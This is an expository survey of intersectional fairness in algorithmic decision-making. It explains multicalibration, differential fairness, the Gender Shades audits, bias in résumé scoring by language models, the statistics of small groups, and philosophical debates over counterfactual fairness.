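Many systems produce a probability, such as a 60% chance that someone will repay a loan, and a bank decides whether to lend. Such scores are usually tested for calibration, which means that about 60% of the people with a score of 60% should repay.

A lender can meet this test for each race and each sex and still misjudge Black women. Suppose it gives all 400 applicants a score of 60%. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 80 Black women and 80 white men would repay, but only 40 Black men and 40 white women would. The repayment rate is therefore 60% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, which matches the score. If the lender approves only people with scores above 70%, it rejects all 100 Black women, 80 of whom would have repaid.

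Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter test, multicalibration. Let *R* be the predicted probability and *C* a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group *S* in *C* and every score *v*:

|P(Y = 1 | R = v, S) − v| ≤ α

Among the members of any listed group who receive a given score, the share with a positive outcome must be within α of that score, with some allowance for scores that very few people receive. The groups can combine protected attributes with anything else in the data, such as "Black women with a steady income". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include only reasonably large groups that a simple computation can identify, because nobody could learn accurate scores for every conceivable group from a limited sample.

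Their method starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group and a score where the predictions are off by more than α. In the example, it would find the Black women with a score of 60% and raise their scores to about 80%. It then searches again, and because each correction reduces the total squared error, the process eventually stops. The final predictions are at least as accurate as the originals. But the search is as hard as the auditing problem that Kearns and colleagues studied.

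Multicalibration corrects errors that a model introduces while learning. Like equalized odds, however, it treats the recorded outcomes as true, so it would reproduce managers' biased ratings. It also doesn't require equal acceptance rates, so a developer who wants to undo past discrimination needs other measures too.

### Comparing subgroups by ratio

Differential fairness, which James Foulds and colleagues proposed in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2020), compares subgroups with one another and ignores their size. For any two subgroups *S₁* and *S₂* and each possible decision *y*:

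e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | S₁) / P(Ŷ = y | S₂) ≤ e^ε

No subgroup may be more than e^ε times as likely as another to receive any decision, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is zero if all subgroups have identical rates. In the hiring example, the system accepts 70% of Black men and 30% of Black women, a ratio of 2.33, so ε is about 0.85. For comparison, the 80 percent rule for acceptance rates corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

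This definition makes separate tests by race and by sex unnecessary. Women's overall acceptance rate is an average of the rates for the subgroups of women, and the same is true of men, so the ratio between women and men can't be larger than the largest ratio between subgroups. The definition also rules out a fairness gerrymander among the attributes the auditor includes.

The definition works badly for very small groups. If a system rejects all four members of a subgroup, the ratio is zero and no value of ε is large enough. Foulds and colleagues therefore add imaginary data to each subgroup. With one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, zero out of four becomes one out of six, or 17%. With a tenth of each, the rate becomes about 2%. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, warn that when there are many protected attributes,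 the result depends mostly on how much imaginary data the analyst adds.

Scholars of intersectionality dispute whether any of these formulas addresses the problem Crenshaw described, but all the formulas would flag the hiring system that passed the tests by race and by sex.

### Gender Shades and the audits that followed

The best-known evidence of a subgroup gap in a commercial product is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled faces as male or female. Existing photograph collections contained mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Because race categories vary between countries, they classified the faces by skin type rather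 than race, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They calculated error rates for four subgroups.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Unlike in the hiring example, tests on one axis would have revealed a problem here. IBM's software misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men. But the figure for women combines error rates of 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, so it describes neither group well.

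The error rate for darker-skinned women was also higher than the separate effects of skin color and sex would predict if added together. Microsoft's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and its error rate was 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. Adding those effects would give a rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%.

Skin color itself may not have caused the errors. Later in 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM altered the skin tone in photographs and found that this had little effect on how a classifier labeled them. They suspected that differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks were responsible. That would affect how a developer fixes the software, but not which people it misclassifies.

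Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, neither of which the first study had named. The difference suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to act, although they could also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test.

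In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, recognizing who someone is. When the software searched a database for a face, Black women had particularly high rates of false matches. Such a false match can lead the police to suspect the wrong person.

#### Hiring with language models

Black men, rather than Black women, can be the worst-treated subgroup. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the applicants names that suggested different races and sexes. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of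 being hired by about one to three percentage points.

An audit by race alone would average Black men's lower scores with Black women's higher ones and could find almost no racial difference. In an earlier study, from 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The models usually favored men's names over women's, yet Black men again did worst, losing in up to 100% of comparisons. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the numbers may be out of date. The direction of the bias was hard to guess in advance, and an auditor who looked only for bias against Black women would have missed the bias against Black men.

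Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits that compare selection rates across combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The auditor may exclude from the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

### Faster searches and small groups

Němeček and colleagues recently tried to make the search for subgroups more reliable by using mixed-integer optimization, a mathematical technique for problems that involve yes-or-no choices. Here, each choice is whether to include an attribute in the description of a group. If the program runs to completion, it always finds the worst-treated subgroup in the data, whereas the methods that Kearns and colleagues used can miss it. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially, but software improvements alone have made solving such problems about 22% faster each year.

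They also proved that a simpler measure finds the same subgroup. It compares a group's share of the people the system selects with its share of the people it rejects. In the hiring example, Black women are 30 of the 200 people selected (15%) and 70 of the 200 rejected (35%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and no other group has a larger one.

The same program can train a fair classifier. It finds a candidate classifier, searches for the worst-treated subgroup, adds a rule protecting that group if the gap is too large, and repeats the process. Němeček and colleagues often needed fewer than ten such rules, although the number of possible subgroups was exponential.

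Many developers skip subgroups with too few people to measure, which can hide a larger problem. Suppose 60 disabled applicants are spread over 12 combinations of race, sex and age, with five people in each. If the system rejects all 60 and the auditor skips every subgroup with fewer than 20 people, the audit misses the rejections. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the subgroups that are large enough, along with every group defined by a single attribute, such as all disabled people.

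The method trains a second model to identify people's groups from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until this becomes difficult. Training a separate second model for each group would be slow, so the method uses one for all the groups. It outperformed earlier methods on standard datasets, especially when many of the subgroups were tiny.

Kim and colleagues also calculated how far a gap measured in a sample could understate the true gap. The number of groups matters little. Testing 1,000 groups instead of 10 multiplies the part of the error that depends on this number by at most 1.7. Reducing the smallest group from 1,000 people to 10 increases it tenfold.

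## Does dividing people into more groups solve the problem?

Subgroup tests can find discrimination that separate tests by race and by sex miss, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group. Some scholars also doubt that a longer list of groups would capture how racism and sexism interact.

### How quickly the numbers run out

The 2024 US standard has seven race and ethnicity categories, and people can mark more than one, which allows 127 combinations. With three gender categories and five age bands, there are 1,905 groups (127 × 3 × 5). A lender with 20,000 applicants would have an average of ten or eleven people per group, and many groups would be empty.

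Suppose one group has ten members and the lender approves three of them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying approval rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%, so the lender might approve such people far less often than others, or more often. If it had approved 300 out of 1,000, the interval would run only from about 27% to 33%. The uncertainty is about how the lender would treat similar people, since its decisions on the original ten are known.

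The count is no smaller in Europe. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) reach 2,592 groups by combining three yes-or-no characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or regions, without including age.

Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 1,905 groups and accepts a 5% risk of error each time could flag about 95 of them even if the system treated everyone alike. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each finding needs much stronger evidence. If a system rejects half of all applicants, rejecting all five applicants from a group would normally count as evidence that it treats that group differently, but after the correction for 1,905 groups, it would have to reject 16 out of 16.

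In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) suggest keeping differences in error rates within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality. This makes a fair model easier to find, but it doesn't help an auditor check small groups. In a group of ten, one decision changes the rate by ten percentage points, so an auditor can't verify a tolerance of five points.

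### A lower standard for small groups

Kearns and colleagues dealt with this noise by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the population and a system selects its members 20 percentage points less often than average. The weighted gap is 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, far below a limit of 0.01. The system would pass even if it rejected every member of the group and accepted everyone else, because the weighted gap could not exceed 0.005.

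In a country of 60 million people, that group has 300,000 members, enough to measure the gap precisely. The formula still gives the group almost no protection, because it depends on the group's share of the population and not on how much data the auditor has.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of fairness across small groups:

- **Minimal justice:** the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of facing discrimination. Weighting by size fails this requirement if those groups are small.
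- **Consistent conceptualization:** the measure must apply its idea of fairness to everyone. A measure that Molina and Loiseau proposed in 2022 fails, because it tolerates severe discrimination as long as few enough people are likely to face it.
- **Incentive compatibility:** the measure must not reward developers for collecting less data or making deliberate mistakes. Weighting by size can reward the former. Demographic parity, which even a flawless system can fail, can reward the latter.

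Weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group supplies 1% of the records, its weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes at a limit of 0.01. If the developer gathers more records until the group supplies 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the model fails, although it is no worse than before. An auditor could avoid this by taking each group's share from a census, but the test would still allow larger gaps in accuracy for small groups.

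When Himmelreich and colleagues added records from only a small group to standard datasets, the weighted gap usually grew, but it did not tend to grow when they enlarged the whole dataset.

They also suggest two measures of whether a system works well enough for every group, rather than equally well. Both use an interval around each group's accuracy. The "optimist" measure is the lowest upper end of any interval, so a system counts as good enough until the data shows otherwise. The "pessimist" measure is the lowest lower end, so a system counts as good enough only once the data shows that it is.

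For example, suppose a system is right about 85% of 1,000 white applicants and 70% of 10 Roma applicants.

| | Interval for white applicants | Interval for Roma applicants | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Roma applicants | 83% to 87% | 46% to 94% | 87% | 46% |
| 1,000 Roma applicants, same accuracy | 83% to 87% | 68% to 72% | 72% | 68% |

Here, more data lowers the optimist's score and raises the pessimist's, so a developer judged by the optimist's score might prefer not to collect more. To test this in practice, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on 18 datasets, gradually adding members of whichever group determined the score. Both scores tended to rise, mainly because more data tended to make the models more accurate. This is reassuring, but they measured accuracy partly on records the models had trained on, which probably inflated it, and a few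 of the groups that determined the score had only one or two members.

Neither score shows how much better a system works for other groups than for the group it serves worst. A system that is 99% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women gets about the same score as one that is 80% accurate for both. Someone enforcing discrimination law would also need to know the gap between groups.

### Adjusting the test to the size of the group

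Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equality as the standard but ask for evidence suited to the group's size. They compare a group's selection rate with everyone else's and ask whether chance could explain the gap. For large groups they use a standard statistical formula. If fewer than 30 people fall into any of four categories (selected or rejected, inside or outside the group), they use a Bayesian method:

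1. Start by treating every possible division of people among the four categories as equally plausible.
2. Update this with the observed numbers.
3. Draw many plausible sets of rates and calculate the gap for each.
4. Report a disparity if the middle 95% of these gaps does not include zero.

They also calculated how many rejections it takes to show that a system disadvantages a group.

| Share of all people the system rejects | Rejections needed in the group |
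|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

If a lender rejects half of all applicants, seven rejections in a group of ten are not enough to show that it treats that group differently. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small to support any finding. An unfair system can pass a fairness test in this zone because the data are too few to reveal the problem.

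Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above ten percentage points. They randomly split the COMPAS and Adult datasets into training and test data 20 times. For one small group in COMPAS, the ten-point rule flagged discrimination in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. For one large group in Adult, the ten-point rule missed a gap of less than ten points that chance could not plausibly explain. In very large groups, however, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so an auditor should also report the size of the gap.

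### Borrowing from related groups

Statisticians can also use partial pooling, which estimates a small group's rate partly from the rates of similar groups. This usually reduces random error, but it can hide the discrimination that subgroup tests are meant to detect.

The hiring system selected half of Black applicants and half of women, but only 30% of Black women. A simple model would use the first two rates to predict a 50% rate for Black women. An analyst might give this prediction as much weight as 20 real applicants. If the system selects 3 of 10 Black women, the estimate is then 43% (13 of 30), which hides most of the 20-point gap. If it selects 30 of 100, the estimate is 33% (40 of 120). Borrowing from the larger groups therefore works worst when the sample is small and the discrimination affects only the combined group.

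Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested whether a model can learn to make predictions about Black women from data on other people. Using 2018 census data from California, they trained each model on a single group, with the same number of people from each group for a given task, and tested it on Black women. In the table, a score of 100 means the model ranks everyone correctly, and 50 means it does no better than chance.

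| Model trained on | High income | Public health insurance | Long journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| White women | 77 | 71 | 63 |
| Black men | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| White men | 76 | 72 | 59 |

For income, data on any group worked about equally well. For health insurance, the best mixture of data on white women and Black men did nearly as well as data that included Black women. For journeys to work, adding data on Black women still helped. The margins of error are one or two points. Whether data on other groups can replace data on Black women therefore depends on the task, and a developer needs some data on Black women to find out.

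### Attributes and oppressions

The philosopher Youjin Kong raises objections that more data would not resolve. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) argues that researchers who define intersectional fairness as equal statistics across subgroups misunderstand both intersectionality and fairness.

Researchers who divide people into more groups study combinations of attributes, such as being Black and a woman, but the harm comes from racism and sexism working together. For example, an audit can show that facial analysis makes the most errors on Black women. Kong asks why the training data contained so few of them. The reasons may include poorly paid workers who were told to collect "human faces" and mostly chose white men, and technology companies that employed few Black women who might have noticed the problem. A company can equalize its error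 rates without changing how these workers are paid and instructed or hiring more Black women.

Kong also argues that an algorithm can select every group at the same rate and still be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. If an algorithm admits a third of each group, the program gets ten white men and one Black woman, which does little to change the field's makeup. Kong thinks a fairer algorithm might admit two or all three of the Black women. Other harms don't involve decisions about individuals. For example, Google searches for "black girls" used to return mostly pornography, and comparing selection rates would not detect that.

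The admissions example is a good argument against treating demographic parity as all that justice requires. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, however, American universities can no longer give applicants this kind of advantage because of their race. The argument is weaker against tests of error rates, because facial analysis can be fair to Black women without making more mistakes about white men.

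Some experiments by Wang and colleagues support Kong's worry that fairness methods leave hierarchies in place. They trained models to predict high incomes and tried five methods for equalizing the true positive rate among Black and white men and women. Four methods cut the largest gap between groups from 13.9 percentage points to between 2.8 and 6.7, while the fifth increased it. But with every method, the group with the most high earners in the data still ranked, on average, above the group with the fewest. If many employers used such models, small disadvantages could add up for the same people.

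In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how AI researchers use the idea of intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", selected 30 papers published in AI journals, conferences and books, and checked each for six themes from the work of sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge.

| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
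|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality (how categories and systems shape one another) | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

Most of the 30 papers reduced intersectionality to fairness across subgroups. One simply joined two columns, ethnicity and marital status, into a new variable called "EthnicMarital". Power came up in 14 of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, but in only two of the other eight.

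The table probably overstates how deeply the papers dealt with these themes, because a paper counted as covering a theme if it answered just one of several questions about it. When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to at least three, the figure for relationality fell from 60% to 7%. The sample is also small and depends on what the search returned, and only one person may have assessed some of the papers, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

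### Where should the splitting stop?

Kong's remaining objection is that researchers must either keep dividing groups forever or stop at an arbitrary point. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce over a billion subgroups. If researchers keep dividing until each group contains one person, every group's selection rate is either 0% or 100%, and a system can make the rates equal only by selecting everyone or no one.

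Limiting the number of groups leaves some people out. If researchers consider only groups with enough data, they may ignore people who are missing from the data because institutions excluded them. If they consider only legally protected characteristics, they ignore people whom the law doesn't yet protect, as it long failed to protect gay and transgender people. Some systems also lack a category for certain groups. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, describes airport body scanners that require the operator to press a button for male or female. Whichever button the operator presses, the scanner is likely to mark Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. The scanner has no nonbinary category, so its records can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers.

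This argument shows that every list of groups is incomplete, but an incomplete list need not be arbitrary. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* (2020), the philosophers Katherine Gasdaglis and Alex Madva treat intersectionality as a guide for inquiry. In their view, researchers should always be ready to find further differences within a category, but they can say something useful before they have listed them all.

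Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, offers a more practical answer: "Only in the abstract does infinite regress become a serious problem." In an actual audit, the law, the history of discrimination and the purpose of the system help determine which groups matter. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang would look at gender, race, age and learning ability, but probably not at marital status or sexual orientation. Wang would test combinations of these only with a specific reason to expect a problem. Location also matters, since American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's.

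Wang also objects to treating all axes alike. One well-known test of language models applied stereotypes about particular groups to every group, so "Women should not be in the STEM fields" became "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which reverses the usual stereotype. Another test produced over 450,000 prompts by inserting about 600 groups, with various descriptions, into 26 sentence templates. Such tests are large mainly because they leave out what the groups mean. Even the rules for counting people differ between axes. Counting a multiracial person as both Black and white can be informative, while counting a nonbinary person as both a man and a woman can be harmful.

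Auditors who rely on context may look only for the discrimination they expect and miss surprises, such as the low scores that language models gave Black men's résumés. To look for unexpected discrimination without running thousands of final tests, they can search half of the records for badly treated groups, then test only those groups on the other half.

#### Choosing groups by experiment

Wang and colleagues found that the best groups for training a model may not be the best ones for testing it. Using the California data, they trained models to predict high incomes and long commutes, with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders labeled as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They then measured how much the true positive rate varied across the most detailed groups.

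The most detailed labels didn't always give the smallest gaps. The smallest gap for journeys to work, about three percentage points, came from a model trained with two groups. Some models may have learned accidental patterns from very small groups, and some groups may have been similar enough to benefit from being combined.

They also tried three ways of handling people whose recorded race was "Other": keeping them as a separate group, assigning each to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or leaving them out of training. For predicting employment, a separate group often gave the best accuracy for these people. For predicting income, no approach was consistently best. In the 2000 census, 97% of people who chose "Other" also identified as Hispanic, so the category was more coherent than its name suggests. This background knowledge was useful but not enough to determine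 which approach would work best.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to use both background knowledge and experiments to choose training groups, but to test the finished model on the finest groups available and show the uncertainty for each. They also warn against reporting only the largest gap between groups. If three groups have true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80%, the largest gap is 70 points. Raising the middle group's rate to 60% leaves that gap unchanged, even though the system now works far better for that group.

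### Detecting harms without explaining them

The best defense of subgroup tests is that they can detect a harm even if they don't explain it. Kong's argument about facial analysis begins with the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru calculated for four subgroups. Without those figures, the companies could have pointed to good average accuracy, and critics would have had less reason to ask how the datasets were made. The critics accept part of this defense. Kong calls equalizing outcomes across subgroups "a step forward", and Ovalle and colleagues say they don't reject subgroup fairness outright.

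This defense doesn't cover groups that nobody recorded or that are too small to test. For these groups, Wang suggests adding qualitative evidence, such as interviews, which can also reveal differences that the existing categories hide. A very small number can itself be evidence. No one could calculate a meaningful promotion rate for the one Black woman at General Motors' St. Louis plant before 1970, but the fact that there was only one is strong evidence about the company's hiring.

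An explanation matters most when someone has to choose a remedy. A subgroup test would have immediately flagged the plant's 1974 layoffs, but it would not have revealed the earlier hiring policy that left Black women with so little seniority. Anyone who knew about that policy could have proposed a remedy for it, such as crediting the women with the years they would have worked if General Motors had hired them earlier.

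## Can race or sex be changed while everything else stays the same?

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. Courts often ask a causal question about one person instead, such as whether an employer would have hired a woman if she had been a man. The magazine Phenomenal World (2019) points out that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation many fairness researchers use, supports his account of discrimination with a ruling in which the court asked what the employer would have done "had the employee been of a different race". In its 2020 ruling on gay and transgender workers, the Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

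Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether anyone can change only a person's race or sex, even in imagination.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the question into a test for software. A decision is fair to someone if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. For a person in group *a* with other recorded features *x*, and for every possible decision *y* and every other group *a′*:

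P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

The notation A←a′ means that the analyst sets the person's group to *a′*. Anything the group influences then changes too, and only background factors it doesn't influence stay fixed. To work out what changes, the analyst needs a causal model, which lists the features that influence one another and gives an equation for each.

Suppose an exam score equals a student's knowledge, minus five points for members of group B, who attend worse schools. A student from group B scores 60.

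1. The analyst works back from the score to the student's knowledge, which is 65.
2. The analyst changes the student's group from B to A.
3. The analyst recalculates the score, which is now 65.

The raw score is 60 in one world and 65 in the other, so an admissions program that uses it can fail the test. A program that uses the estimate of knowledge passes, because that estimate is 65 in both worlds.

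Kusner and colleagues applied two versions of this idea to data on 21,790 American law students. One version predicted first-year grades from an estimate of each student's knowledge, the other from the part of earlier scores that race and sex did not explain. Their typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, respectively, so both were only slightly less accurate than a model that used everything, including race and sex, which had an error of 0.873. But they judged which models were fair by assuming that their causal model was true, and they acknowledge that many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments.

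### Sex, department and admission

The standard example of a causal diagram comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and the overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place.

Pearl draws boxes for the applicant's sex (which Pearl labels "gender"), department choice, and admission. Arrows run from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. Pearl identifies the direct arrow with intentional discrimination. To isolate it, an analyst lets applicants choose departments as they do now and imagines changing only the sex on their forms. This assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others.

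Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex doesn't work like this. Their argument has five steps:

1. An arrow from sex to department treats them as two separate things, one of which brings about the other.
2. Some facts have a different relation. August doesn't cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere, because August is part of what "summer" means there. Similarly, Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Philosophers call such relations constitutive.
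3. Being a woman is partly a social position, and expectations about suitable subjects and careers help to make up that position. In their words, "math is a male-y thing".
4. If society dropped those expectations, being a woman would mean something different, and might have different consequences in an admissions office.
5. The diagram therefore presents parts of sex as its effects, and the line between "direct" and "indirect" effects loses its justification.

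They support this with a moral argument. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. Rejecting women is a more serious wrong because of how society treats women, and the diagram puts much of that treatment in boxes separate from the one for sex.

The earlobe example explains why sex deserves legal protection, but it doesn't prove that every social pattern is part of sex. One could say that a trait deserves protection because it has had so many bad effects, and still count them as effects rather than parts of the trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also concede that changing one feature of an individual is easy. A researcher can tell an employer that a Catholic applicant never goes to Mass and see how the employer responds. Their objection is therefore strongest against imagined societies, such as one where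 equal numbers of men and women apply to study math, and weaker against experiments on single applications.

They propose replacing causal diagrams with "constitutive diagrams", which show the social facts that make up a category, but don't explain how an auditor would calculate anything from one.

### What should stay fixed?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies a similar argument to the law. Discrimination, like "cruelty", is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an act and condemns it. Measuring the effect of race therefore can't establish discrimination by itself. A court or researcher also needs an account of the social meanings that make up the category and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given those meanings.

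The Supreme Court's 2020 ruling illustrates the problem. Gerald Bostock, one of the workers, was a gay man whose employer had fired him. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a lesbian, because she would share his attraction to the same sex. She would also have lost her job, so they concluded that the firing was not sex discrimination. Both sides changed his sex and kept his attraction the same, but they described that attraction differently. The instruction to change one thing at a time can't determine which side was right.

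Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, find the same gap in software. Their example is the claim that if an applicant named Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission. Somebody has to decide what else would be different about the imaginary Nora. She could be white but have the same school, neighborhood and surname, or she could have grown up in a typical white family and attended a richer school. An admissions program might reject one version and accept the other. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that developers should state openly, including whom they consulted about what race is and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

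They also suggest that counterfactual fairness may make sense only if race is a biological trait. That goes too far, because changing an entirely social category can also have effects. Making someone a manager, for example, changes how colleagues treat them.

### Changing a name on a résumé

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", with elements such as skin color, dialect and neighborhood. An experimenter can change one element and measure the result, even though nobody can change the whole bundle.

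Résumé experiments vary an applicant's apparent race by changing the name. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. In 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues reported an experiment with over 83,000 applications to large American companies, in which the callback gap was about two percentage points.

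Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments without claiming that they change anyone's race. They change a signal, the applicant's name, and this is informative because employers treat the name as evidence of race. Statisticians D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin had earlier proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Weinberger replies that perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal model, because earlier discrimination may have weakened an applicant's qualifications, and the current employer's perception can't have caused that.

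Signal tests are even easier with software, because a developer can run one résumé through the same program under two names. The study that found that language models gave Black men lower scores used names this way. But such a test shows only how the program responds to that signal at that stage. A program that never receives names will pass even if it penalizes applicants from mostly Black neighborhoods.

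Counterfactual fairness can detect some of these hidden problems. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges owners of red cars more because aggressive drivers like red. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Changing the name on a policy would not reveal the overcharge, but a correct causal model would. The insurer can't be sure its model is correct, though, so the counterfactual test gives a less certain answer than changing the name.

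### When equal records mean different things

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply their objection to perceived race as well. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to assume a lower social class or a criminal record. If such assumptions are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who tries to isolate perceived race by removing them also removes part of perceived race.

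They also argue that people interpret the rest of a file in light of race. Suppose the police make an arrest for 20% of thefts by white people and 40% of thefts by Black people. If a white man and a Black man each have two arrests, a rough estimate is that the white man has stolen ten times and the Black man five times. A prosecutor who charges both is treating equal records equally, even though the white man has probably stolen more often.

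In a 2022 study, Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their case files were similar, and concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging in the jurisdiction they studied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the finding shows an absence of discrimination only if people with the same number of arrests deserve the same treatment, which is a moral premise that the data can't establish.

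They don't dispute the moral conclusions of most résumé studies. Those conclusions also depend on a premise, but few people would reject the idea that equally good résumés deserve equal consideration. The premise about arrests is harder to defend where policing is unequal. The objection is therefore a good reason for researchers to state and defend their comparisons, but not to stop making them.

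### Race and its parts in separate models

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues give the most developed recent reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). They accept that social facts may partly constitute race, but deny that this rules out causal models. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A diagram in which redness causes crimson would make no sense, because crimson is a kind of red. But a researcher can build one model with exact shades and another with broad colors, and use both to explain why the bird pecks.

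In the same way, a detailed model can include names, appearance, ancestry and social position, while a broader one includes race. Changing a name is then one way of changing race in the broader model. Nobody has to treat the name as an effect of race, so the problem with modularity disappears.

Measuring "the effect of race" works well only if different ways of changing race have about the same effect. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé lowers the callback rate by three percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by ten. The effect of race is then not a single number, and researchers would do better to report the two results separately. Mossé and colleagues say that whether race has consistent enough effects is largely an empirical question.

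They also separate two causal questions that critics tend to conflate. One is whether Berkeley would have admitted a particular woman if she had been a man. The other is what would have happened if people had not thought of math as a male subject. A court hearing her complaint needs an answer to the first question, but the second is more useful to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann because they are more interested in changing the social meaning of sex.

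### People whom others classify differently

Counterfactual fairness normally gives each person one value of the protected attribute *A*. This doesn't suit someone like Ana Peralta, the invented New Yorker whom a security guard sees as Black and a landlord on the phone takes for Hispanic. "If Ana had been white" means something different in the shop than on the phone. Signal tests can handle this difference because a researcher could vary the skin tone in a photograph to test the shop's software, and the accent or surname to test the landlord. Each result would apply only to its own setting.

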